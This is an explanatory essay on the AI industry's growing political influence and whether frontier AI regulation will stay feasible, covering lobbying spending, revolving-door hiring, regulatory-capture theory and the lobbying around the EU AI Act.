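# The AI industry's political power and how long frontier AI regulation stays feasible

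## How companies gain power over their own regulation

Frontier AI regulation legally requires the companies that develop the most capable AI models to do things such as test their models, submit to audits, report serious incidents, pay for harm or hold a licence. Legislators in Brussels, Washington and several US state capitals have argued over such requirements since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Over the same period, the companies that the rules would bind, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have gained considerable political influence. They lobby governments and exchange staff with them, and they and their investors fund election campaigns. Some have also pressed Congress to override state AI laws.

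Many people who want binding rules think time to pass them is running out, and their strongest argument starts with revenue. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by an American nonprofit that wants tighter campaign-finance law, puts US AI revenue at about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, already above $100 billion in 2026. A company that earns more can spend more on politics and has more to lose from any given rule. Employees, shareholders, towns with data centers, and armed forces that use its models also come to depend on it. Each year of delay adds to the opposition a bill would face, so a rule that legislators don't pass soon may never pass.

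On the rival view, all of this is true, but public concern is growing too, perhaps faster. As AI affects more people's work, schooling and electricity bills, more of them want it controlled, and politicians can win votes by controlling it. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their own area. But the respondents mostly gave environmental and quality-of-life reasons, and may have no opinion about model audits.

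### Channels of influence

Several of the clearest examples of corporate influence come from research unrelated to AI. *Lobbying and Policy Change*, by the political scientists Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), followed 98 federal policy issues to see who got what they wanted.

Baumgartner and colleagues describe an ordinary case of lobbying, the direct persuasion of officials. In 1997 the Interior Department's chief lawyer decided that a mining company could have only one ore-processing site per mineral claim. The industry asked Congress to undo the decision, and by the end of 1999 it had won an exemption for a single proposed mine in Washington state. After George W. Bush became president, his appointees withdrew the policy.

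Election spending works partly by discouraging politicians from acting. A lobbyist told the same researchers about an ally in Congress who voted the lobbyist's way but "did not twist arms" for the cause, because he hoped to raise money from high-tech companies. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, much of the big money has gone through super PACs and dark-money groups. Super PACs may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Dark-money groups are nonprofits that don't name their donors. According to Campaign Legal Center, AI companies, executives and investors put over $180 million into such groups ahead of the 2026 midterms.

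The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts oversee. In 2011 a member of the Federal Communications Commission left to become a vice president at the cable company Comcast, little more than a year after casting pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) uses the episode to warn against quick conclusions, because it makes improper influence plausible but does not prove it.

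Companies also pay for other people's research and advocacy. Around 2000, telephone companies wanted Congress to repeal a 3 percent tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. They funded the whole campaign and recruited consumer and Mexican-American organizations to represent it publicly. "You have to put a human face on this," one member of the coalition explained. Repeal would have saved these organizations' members money, so they had their own reason to support it. This kind of influence is hard to judge because a group that takes a company's money can also sincerely hold the opinion it promotes.

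Businesses have structural power when they can influence policy without lobbying. Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business holds a "privileged position" in a market economy because officials depend on it for jobs and growth, and voters punish officials when either falters. He later described the market as a prison, an idea that Farrelly (2007) illustrates with the minimum wage in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*. A government that doubled it overnight would risk unemployment or a sluggish economy, and the punishment would follow automatically, without employers conspiring. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* gives a modern example in Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a factory. Lindblom's idea is difficult to test because a government that drops a rule for fear of losing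 investment looks, from outside, much like one that never saw a need for the rule.

### Why a small industry can beat a large public

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) underlies most theories of business influence. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and be worth $20 to each of 330 million people. The rule is worth having, because the public gains $6.6 billion and the companies lose $5 billion. But each company has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while no citizen will give up a weekend for $20, especially since he gets the benefit anyway if others do the work, which economists call free riding. The companies therefore organize because their costs are concentrated, and the public doesn't because its benefits are diffuse. Frontier AI fits this pattern closely, since regulation would impose costs on a handful of developers and benefit everyone who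 might be spared an accident.

The economist George Stigler applied the argument to regulation. He took from Olson the point that small producer groups organize better than consumers, according to ProMarket (2021), a publication on the politics of business. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Parties need votes and resources, and industries can supply both. If a legislator denies favors to ten industries, all ten will fund a more compliant successor, while the many voters who gain a little from each refusal will hardly notice.

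Stigler's evidence included limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to trucks. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, roads were good, and rail hauls were long enough that trucks threatened the railroads less. Texas and Louisiana set a limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations and 14,000 for trucks that served only one. His second test, on occupational licensing, produced weaker results, which he admitted were "not robust." ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and cites that famous sentence as an example.

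Stigler also conjectured that legislation costs larger industries more to obtain, because they ask for things that cost society more and so arouse more opposition. He guessed that this cost rises more slowly than the industry's size. If he was right, growth favors the AI industry on balance, but by less than its revenue would suggest.

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation toward the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the term in his article, though it has been associated with him ever since. People cite the risk of capture to argue both for and against AI rules. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), fast innovation, concentrated resources and companies' superior knowledge of their own products all make capture more likely, and AI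 has all three. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator because powerful developers might bend it to their own ends. Supporters of early rules have to answer that objection, since acting quickly doesn't help if the industry writes the statute.

Accusations of regulatory capture are easy to make, but Carpenter and Moss set three conditions for proving them. The accuser must define the public interest in a way that evidence could refute, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended and worked for the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. To illustrate how easily scholars fall short of this standard, they cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new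 Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would in time come to share the railroads' views. Historians have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected them to.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak when the industry dilutes a rule that still does more good than harm, and strong when the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. They add "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken or dismantle rules that bind them. One of their examples is preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides a lower level's laws. In the 1990s and early 2000s, federal banking agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks. Critics of the AI companies mostly allege something like corrosive capture,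 which is nearly the opposite of the entry barriers that worried Stigler.

### When the public is watching

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet politics and business power*, argues that whether business wins depends on salience, meaning how much voters notice and care about an issue. The book compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. People lose their jobs in takeovers, yet the public rarely takes an interest in takeover rules, so parties and legislatures stay away and organized managers get their way. When voters do care about an issue, politicians have to answer to them, and the managers' expertise and access count for less. A decade later, Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, judged that quiet politics was still thriving despite the rise of populism.

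For AI, this favors the rival view. But AI may get a lot of public attention while the clause that decides which models need an audit gets as little as takeover law does. An industry can therefore lose the public debate and still get the definitions it wants.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) introduced the term "policy window," a period in which a given law has a realistic chance of passing. Kingdon described three streams that usually run separately: problems that catch officials' attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and the political mood, including who holds office. A window opens when someone joins all three. It closes when attention moves on, officials feel they have dealt with the problem, or the people in power change. But Kingdon's windows also reopen, some on schedule with elections and expiring laws, others after a disaster. The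 claim that AI regulation has only one window, which will close for good, therefore goes well beyond Kingdon and assumes that the industry will have grown too strong to lose even when the next window opens.

### What happened to 98 issues

Baumgartner and colleagues studied a random sample of lobbying issues, whereas most accounts of lobbying begin with a scandal or a famous bill. They drew organizations at random from federal lobbying reports, with busier organizations more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the most recent federal issue he or she had worked on. The issues ranged from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing facilities. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and tracked each issue for about four years.

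In a study of 98 policy fights, money did little to predict which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52 percent of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47 percent. Across eight kinds of resource, the side with more won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, which was never distinguishable from chance. The researchers think this is because a strong push on one side draws in strong opponents, and rich groups often ally with poor ones. Resources were badly lopsided in only 19 of the fights. In seven of those, the defenders of existing policy had far more resources, and they won six.

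Policy stayed the same on most issues. After two years, 68 issues had seen no change, and after four years, 58 still had seen none. Of the issues where policy had changed by then, 27 had seen significant change and 13 only modest change. The study's statistical models, which hold other factors constant, suggest what affected the outcomes within two years.

| What varies | Outcome | Probability before | Probability after |
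|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders' resource advantage rises from the 20th to the 80th percentile | Existing policy survives | 76% | 94% |
| The president's administration pushes for change | Existing policy survives | 88% | 29% |
| Challengers' resource advantage rises from the 20th to the 80th percentile | Policy changes | 17% | 32% |
| The president's administration defends existing policy | Policy changes | 24% | 6% |

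A resource advantage helped modestly, but the effect faded by the fourth year. The White House mattered far more. The bias toward the status quo helps an AI company that opposes a new federal duty, but works against one that wants Congress to override state AI laws.

The evidence on salience is less clear. Policy changed within four years on 19 of the 34 issues that drew high or very high attention from media and government, compared with 21 of the other 64. This difference gives the rival view only limited support, because the researchers' test across all four levels of attention did not reach statistical significance. They also note that an issue may draw attention because change is already likely, in which case the attention did not cause the change.

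The study doesn't prove that money is harmless. It predates super PACs. As Baumgartner and colleagues stress, the policies that survived were the product of earlier lobbying, and a random sample of live issues leaves out those that people were afraid to raise. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) offers a way to reconcile these results with the political scientist Martin Gilens's finding that policy tends to follow the positions of the most powerful interest groups. Spending on opposing sides can cancel out overall while a few entrenched groups at the top still get much of what they want. The amount AI companies spend doesn't by itself show whether they have joined that top tier.

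### What "politically feasible" means

Claims that regulation is becoming less feasible are hard to check unless they specify a rule and a date. Political feasibility is best treated as the probability that a named kind of binding rule will be enacted within a stated period. For example, a forecaster can estimate the chance that Congress will require outside audits of frontier models by the end of 2028, and later check whether it did. The thesis is that if a rule still has not passed by 2030, its chance of being enacted in the following two years will be lower than its two-year chance is today. The rival view is that the chance will be higher.

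Policy changed on 30 of the 98 issues (31 percent) in the first two years, and on 10 of the remaining 68 (15 percent) in the next two. Delay may have made change less likely, but the rate could just as well have dropped because the easy issues changed first, leaving the hard ones.

Procedure accounts for much of the difficulty of passing a federal law. A bill starts in the House of Representatives or the Senate and goes to a committee, where most bills die because the chair never calls a vote. A bill that leaves committee needs a simple majority in the House. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate indefinitely (a filibuster) unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, so most bills need 60 votes in practice. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president can then sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill that hasn't passed when the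 two-year Congress ends has to start again. Sponsors can sometimes get around these obstacles by attaching a measure to a spending or defense bill that Congress feels obliged to pass. Certain budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but they must mainly concern taxes and spending.

The campaign to repeal the telephone tax failed even though it had money, the support of close to 100 groups and no organized opposition. The House passed the repeal in May 2000 with two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities and did not act on it. In October its supporters tried attaching it to a Treasury spending bill, which President Clinton vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the time the next Congress met, the budget surplus that had made repeal affordable was gone, and the proposal died in committee.

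## Lobbying budgets and hiring between AI companies and governments

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of developers that ignored its safety standards. He also wanted independent auditors to check the models. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate for regulation. Critics suspected self-interest, since OpenAI could afford a license more easily than a start-up could.

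In March 2025, OpenAI instead urged the White House to preempt state AI laws and rely on voluntary partnerships between developers and the federal government. In May, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval to release powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. He may have changed his mind, but Donald Trump had also returned to the White House promising less regulation, and OpenAI had far more revenue to protect.

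AI companies may never have supported rules in private as much as they did in public. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, reported that many companies sounded cooperative in public but argued for permissive or voluntary rules in closed-door meetings. Public opinion has since made it harder for them to oppose regulation outright. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a group that favors AI regulation, thinks chief executives can no longer fight every rule, so each tries to get into "the driver's seat" and shape the rules instead.

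### Spending since 2023

OpenAI had no registered federal lobbyists when Altman first testified. It hired some that November, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The table gives federal lobbying expenses in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
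|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.7 | 2.99 | 2.22 | – |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 0.72 | 3.1 | 3.53 | – |
| Nvidia | at most 0.6 | 0.64 | 4.95 | 2.55 | – |
| *These three together* | about 1 | 3.1 | 11.0 | 8.3 | 6 to 7.5 |
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.2 | 26.3 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Google | 12.0 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 6.5 | – |
| Microsoft | 9.0 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 5.0 | – |

All of these figures come from the companies' quarterly reports to Congress, but different sources added them up. Most of the totals for 2023 and 2024 are from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025), and most of those for 2025 are from Issue One. Google's 2025 total is from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Anthropic's first three entries are from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, TechCrunch and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*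 (2026). Most of the figures for early 2026 are from the Financial Times, as reported in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* on the Norwegian site digi.no. Those for Nvidia and Meta combine Issue One's first-quarter figures, republished by the campaign group Tech Oversight, with Issue One's second-quarter figures.

Sources sometimes report different totals. Issue One's 2025 figure for Alphabet, Google's parent, is $16.6 million, higher than the $13.1 million for Google alone because Alphabet's subsidiaries file separately. Issue One also reports that Microsoft's spending fell by 2 percent from 2024 to 2025. The table shows an increase only because it uses different sources for the two years, and its 2024 figure is lower than Issue One's.

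OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it from 2026. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), a report by the Albanian news outlet 24 ore, gives a combined figure of nearly $6 million for the same quarter, a record for each company. Double counting may explain the gap, because a company with its own lobbyists includes its payments to outside firms in its report, and those firms report the same money as income. POGO's figures are therefore best for measuring growth within its own series and shouldn't be compared with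 the yearly totals in the table.

Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in that quarter, the most of any big technology company. One social media company was still spending about as much as two leading AI labs and the dominant AI chip maker combined, or slightly less.

The labs' budgets are nonetheless growing much faster than those of the older companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent 23 percent more in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, while combined spending by seven established technology companies, including Nvidia and Tesla, stayed flat at $21.25 million, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). A wider group of 11 companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of the year, only 10 percent more than a year before, according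 to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The growth so far comes mostly from newcomers building lobbying offices that Google and Microsoft already had.

Not all of this money was spent opposing regulation. POGO notes that some of the companies favor more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Anthropic has publicly backed some binding rules for frontier developers. It also lobbied on the GAIN AI Act in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The bill would have made American chipmakers offer their chips to American buyers before foreign ones. Anthropic supported it and Nvidia opposed it, so POGO's combined total includes money the two companies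 spent on opposite sides of the same bill.

Some of the rest of the spending was defensive, since a company that must negotiate with the government to keep selling its product will hire lobbyists whatever its views on audits. Anthropic's record quarter for lobbying, in the spring of 2026, coincided with a dispute in which the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company and its models went offline. Axios lists export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards and defense procurement among the subjects it lobbied on. OpenAI's list for the same quarter included copyright, cloud computing and privacy.

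### What a lobbying report leaves out

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company reports roughly what it spent on influencing Congress and federal agencies, which issues and bills it raised, and which chambers or agencies it contacted. It doesn't have to name the officials it met, reveal whether it wanted a bill to pass, or divide its spending among issues. The American Medical Association spent $21.2 million in one year on lobbying that included AI, but *AI Lobby Expands* points out that AI probably accounted for little of that total.

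The largest totals in the table also include lobbying on issues other than AI. Meta's lobbyists, for example, also work on privacy and children's online safety. Issue One says that in 2026 the company tried to insert legal immunity into a Senate bill on the latter. That immunity could easily matter more to Meta than any rule on frontier models. Of the companies in the table, only OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little besides AI, have totals that come close to measuring AI lobbying, and even theirs cover energy, copyright and government contracts.

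Federal lobbying reports normally exclude lobbying in Brussels and lobbying of state legislatures, which have passed most American AI laws. They also omit advertising, grants to think tanks, and election spending, which has far exceeded the labs' lobbying budgets. Employees who spend less than a fifth of their working time lobbying don't have to register, so a chief executive can spend a week meeting senators without being listed as a lobbyist.

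Trade associations file lobbying reports under their own names. TechNet reported $440,000 for the second quarter of 2026 and NetChoice $60,000, but their reports don't show which members wanted what. *Generative Influence*, a study by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which lobbied the White House in 2025. Lobbying reports don't cover meetings of the committees in which power companies and their customers negotiate the rules of regional electricity markets. Data center companies also work through these committees, according to the study.

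### Counting lobbyists

Tanglis and O'Grady searched six years of House lobbying reports for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers. The number of lobbyists who reported working on any of these stayed around 1,300 until 2022, then climbed to 3,570 in 2025. By then they made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent. The number of organizations employing them rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000.

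Other counts are lower but show the same sudden rise. Henshall reports 158 organizations for 2022 and 451 for 2023. The Financial Times found more than 500 in the first half of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*. That was almost double the number for early 2023 but no higher than in early 2024, which suggests that much of the increase came before the fight over preempting state laws began.

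Public Citizen's data on the growth in AI lobbying support a less dramatic account than its own description of a corporate siege that has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Its count includes any lobbyist who mentioned AI once, even one who spent the year on hospital payments. Software and similar companies employed only 30 percent of the corporate lobbyists, and the rest worked for drug makers, banks, retailers and companies in almost every other industry. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the 31 largest employers the study lists.

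Many of these organizations use AI but don't build it, so a duty to test frontier models would cost them little directly. Some oppose the AI companies. For example, the Recording Industry Association of America, whose members accuse AI companies of copying their music, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government.

Tanglis and O'Grady counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client and found that companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the pairings, and universities, unions and advocacy groups for the other 18 percent. Academics feel outnumbered, and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns for AI safety, compared advising Congress on AI to explaining something "in the front row of a heavy metal concert," in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*.

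The six companies in the table paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One, or about two for every three members of Congress. Alphabet had 111 of them and Meta had 86.

### Small beside drugs and oil

The frontier labs still spend little on federal lobbying compared with other industries. Makers of drugs and other health products spent more than $380 million in 2024, and oil and gas companies spent roughly $150 million, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles lobbying data. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $6 million in 2025. The technology industry as a whole spent $109 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026), or about 2 percent of the $5.3 billion that Bloomberg Government counted for all federal lobbying. Meta is the exception, since it spent more in 2025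 than any other company.

These comparisons are evidence against the claim that AI companies have already bought protection from regulation, but they don't show that the companies couldn't do so later. Campaign Legal Center reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion. Either could easily afford to increase its lobbying budget fiftyfold, so the size of the budget presumably depends on what additional lobbying would achieve. Baumgartner and colleagues found that the richer side won about half the time, which suggests that additional lobbying may not achieve very much.

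Issue One disagrees, saying the industry's 2025 spending "paid off" when Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December. The order gave several companies something they wanted. But Issue One's claim is the kind of inference that Carpenter and Moss warn against, because the president had his own reasons for favoring the industry and might have signed the order anyway. In Baumgartner and colleagues' data, the administration's position mattered much more than resources did. If AI policy works the same way, who advises the president matters more than how many lobbyists Google employs.

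### How experts think influence works

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture in the United States, which companies were trying to bring them about, and how. Most of the experts worried about an absence of regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favored some goals at the expense of others.

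| Channel of influence | Interviews in which it came up (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over researchers, for example by funding them | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials defer to prestigious companies | 7 |
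| Media capture | 7 |

Lobbying reports cover only part of the table's second row. If the experts are right, a company may gain more by persuading senators to talk about competition with China than by arguing over the text of a bill. Hiring between AI companies and governments is not among the six channels that came up most often, although it could help companies use several of them.

Wei and colleagues interviewed only seventeen people, too few to represent the field, and recorded what they believed without testing whether any channel had changed a policy. The interviews also predate Trump's second term, when technology investors took up posts in the White House. In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) use Kingdon's three streams to reach a similar conclusion. They argue that large technology companies now influence all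 three by defining problems, offering solutions and cultivating politicians. Their argument is also an interpretation, and neither study measures how much less likely an audit requirement has become.

### From the companies into government

In December 2024 Trump chose David Sacks, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks sold some prominent holdings, including stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. But Issue One, citing his filings, says he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. The December 2025 order gave him a role in organizing legal challenges to state AI laws. Those challenges could affect the value of the investments, even if he sincerely believes in the policy.

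In the same month, Trump appointed Sriram Krishnan as a senior adviser on AI policy. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments. Michael Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, then an executive at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. In March 2025 the Senate confirmed him as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Public Citizen counted 44 lobbyists working on AI for Scale AI that year, almost as many as for Google.

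Other executives advise the president without leaving their companies. In 2026 the White House named Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen to an advisory council. Issue One calls this a seat at the table for people whose companies the government should be overseeing. Council members have no vote on policy, but they get a more reliable hearing than any university or union.

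In October 2025 Sacks publicly accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear about AI. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied with a statement stressing how much the company cooperated with the administration. Sacks was accusing, and Amodei defending, a company that had something to gain from the outcome, so neither is a neutral judge of who has captured whom.

Supporters of stricter rules have placed people in government too. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for fellows who worked on AI in Congress. Fortune (2023) described the program as a quiet attempt to sway officials from the inside, and many of Politico's sources called it a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. The foundation's concern about catastrophic risks was longstanding and probably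 sincere, but so is many businessmen's dislike of regulation, and both should be judged by the same standard.

### From government into the companies

AI companies have recruited officials from both parties. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 to test their models. She left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic the same year. Anthropic also hired Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council, to lead its national security policy work.

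Less famous people do most of the lobbying. OpenAI's four in-house lobbyists had "deep congressional roots" in 2025, according to the legislative-data site Legis1. Congress.wiki lists Cheri Bustos, a former Democratic congresswoman, among OpenAI's outside lobbyists. Tony Samp, the head of AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, used to be a senior adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich, according to a lobbying registration published by ProPublica. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former congressman Garret Graves lead the AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include Meta, Microsoft and Google. Three former members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission have gone to work for or advise companies connected with data centers or electric utilities, according to Tanglis and O'Grady.

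In Britain, the most prominent hires have been former ministers. Rishi Sunak took part-time jobs advising Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. As prime minister, he had hosted the first international AI safety summit and set up what became the AI Security Institute. The committee that vetted such appointments told him not to lobby the government for either company, and he said he would give the pay to charity. Two months later, OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former chancellor of the exchequer, to run its dealings with governments that want AI infrastructure. Osborne had left office nine years earlier, so any contacts he had among ministers were probably old.

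People with ties to AI companies have also moved into government. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, became chair of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023. Jade Leung went from OpenAI to the institute that succeeded the taskforce, and in 2025 became the prime minister's adviser on AI.

A list like this can't show how common such moves are, because reporters write about the famous ones. A useful study would cover everyone who left a given post and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who stayed. That comparison is possible for other parts of government.

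### Expertise or access

Governments have strong reasons to hire from industry. They can't test a frontier model without people who understand how developers train one, and most of those people have worked at a handful of companies. Britain's institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as a research director. Paul Christiano, who had helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots while at OpenAI, became head of safety at the American institute in 2024. Officials who know nothing about the technology would depend on the companies for information, which is one of the channels of industry influence that worried Wei's experts.

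Companies similarly say they hire officials because they know how policy works. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen tested this explanation in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) by tracking lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists generated fell by 24 percent. The drop was immediate and long-lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been senior or sat on powerful committees. Lobbyists still know the procedure after their old boss leaves, so their revenue should not have fallen if clients were paying for that knowledge.

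Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi similarly found in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014) that when politicians moved to new committees, lobbyists connected to them tended to switch subjects and follow them. Specialists earned a premium for expertise, but lobbyists with many connections earned a much larger one. Clients were evidently paying largely for access, though that doesn't prove they got the policies they wanted.

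The evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a company job makes officials lenient. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. Those who later went to private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps because winning demonstrated their skills. The exceptions included lawyers who joined Washington firms that defended clients against the commission. By contrast, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents tended to be of lower quality.

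The prospect of a job at an AI company could make government model testers more diligent or more lenient. Testers who find a dangerous flaw that a company missed improve their chances of being hired by a lab, so their ambition serves the public. But when they judge whether a company's safety plan is good enough, a lenient decision may please a future employer, and outsiders won't be able to tell. Requiring testers to publish their methods and to wait before joining a company they have assessed would reduce that temptation, but it would also make the job less attractive to people whom the labs can pay several times as much.

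## The EU AI Act: lobbying before and after it became law

The European Union's AI Act has placed binding duties on developers of the most capable models since August 2025. AI companies lobbied to narrow those duties while legislators were writing the Act, and some asked for a pause after it passed. The Act is therefore a good test of whether passing a law ends the dispute over regulation.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, in which national governments vote, each amend the proposal and then negotiate a common text. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. It set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. By 2022, legislators were considering whether to class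 these models as high-risk too.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in June 2022, and that September the company sent EU officials a seven-page paper. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) published the paper and described official records of OpenAI's meetings. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. It asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have made generative AI high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It also wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting exam questions that a person would check.

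The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and no longer suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its views and that it supported the EU's goals. In May, Altman had said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the threat.

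These documents prove that OpenAI sought narrower rules in private while calling for regulation in public. It is unclear whether its paper changed the law, because Microsoft and Google were making much the same argument. Parliament also added a separate category for powerful models, with duties that included risk assessment. OpenAI said it supported the new category, which developed into the part of the Act that binds it today.

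### France, Germany and Italy

By autumn 2023, negotiators were moving toward a two-tier scheme with extra duties for developers of the most powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed this and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish information about their models, but at first they would face no penalties for breaking the codes. Parliament's negotiators refused, and for a few weeks the whole Act seemed at risk.

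Germany had the developer Aleph Alpha to protect, and France had Mistral, a start-up that was then seven months old. Cédric O, President Macron's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder. He warned that the Act could kill the company. The French magazine *Capital* reported that Mistral shares he had bought for €176 were worth about €23 million on paper by the end of 2023.

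O's career is as clear a case of the revolving door as any in Washington, but it doesn't show that he determined French policy. Macron had announced a national AI strategy in 2018, five years before Mistral existed, and might well have defended a French developer even if O hadn't been advising it. Mistral had few employees and little revenue, so its influence came mostly from what governments hoped it would become. If structural power can rest on expected jobs, a company may have it long before it can afford many lobbyists.

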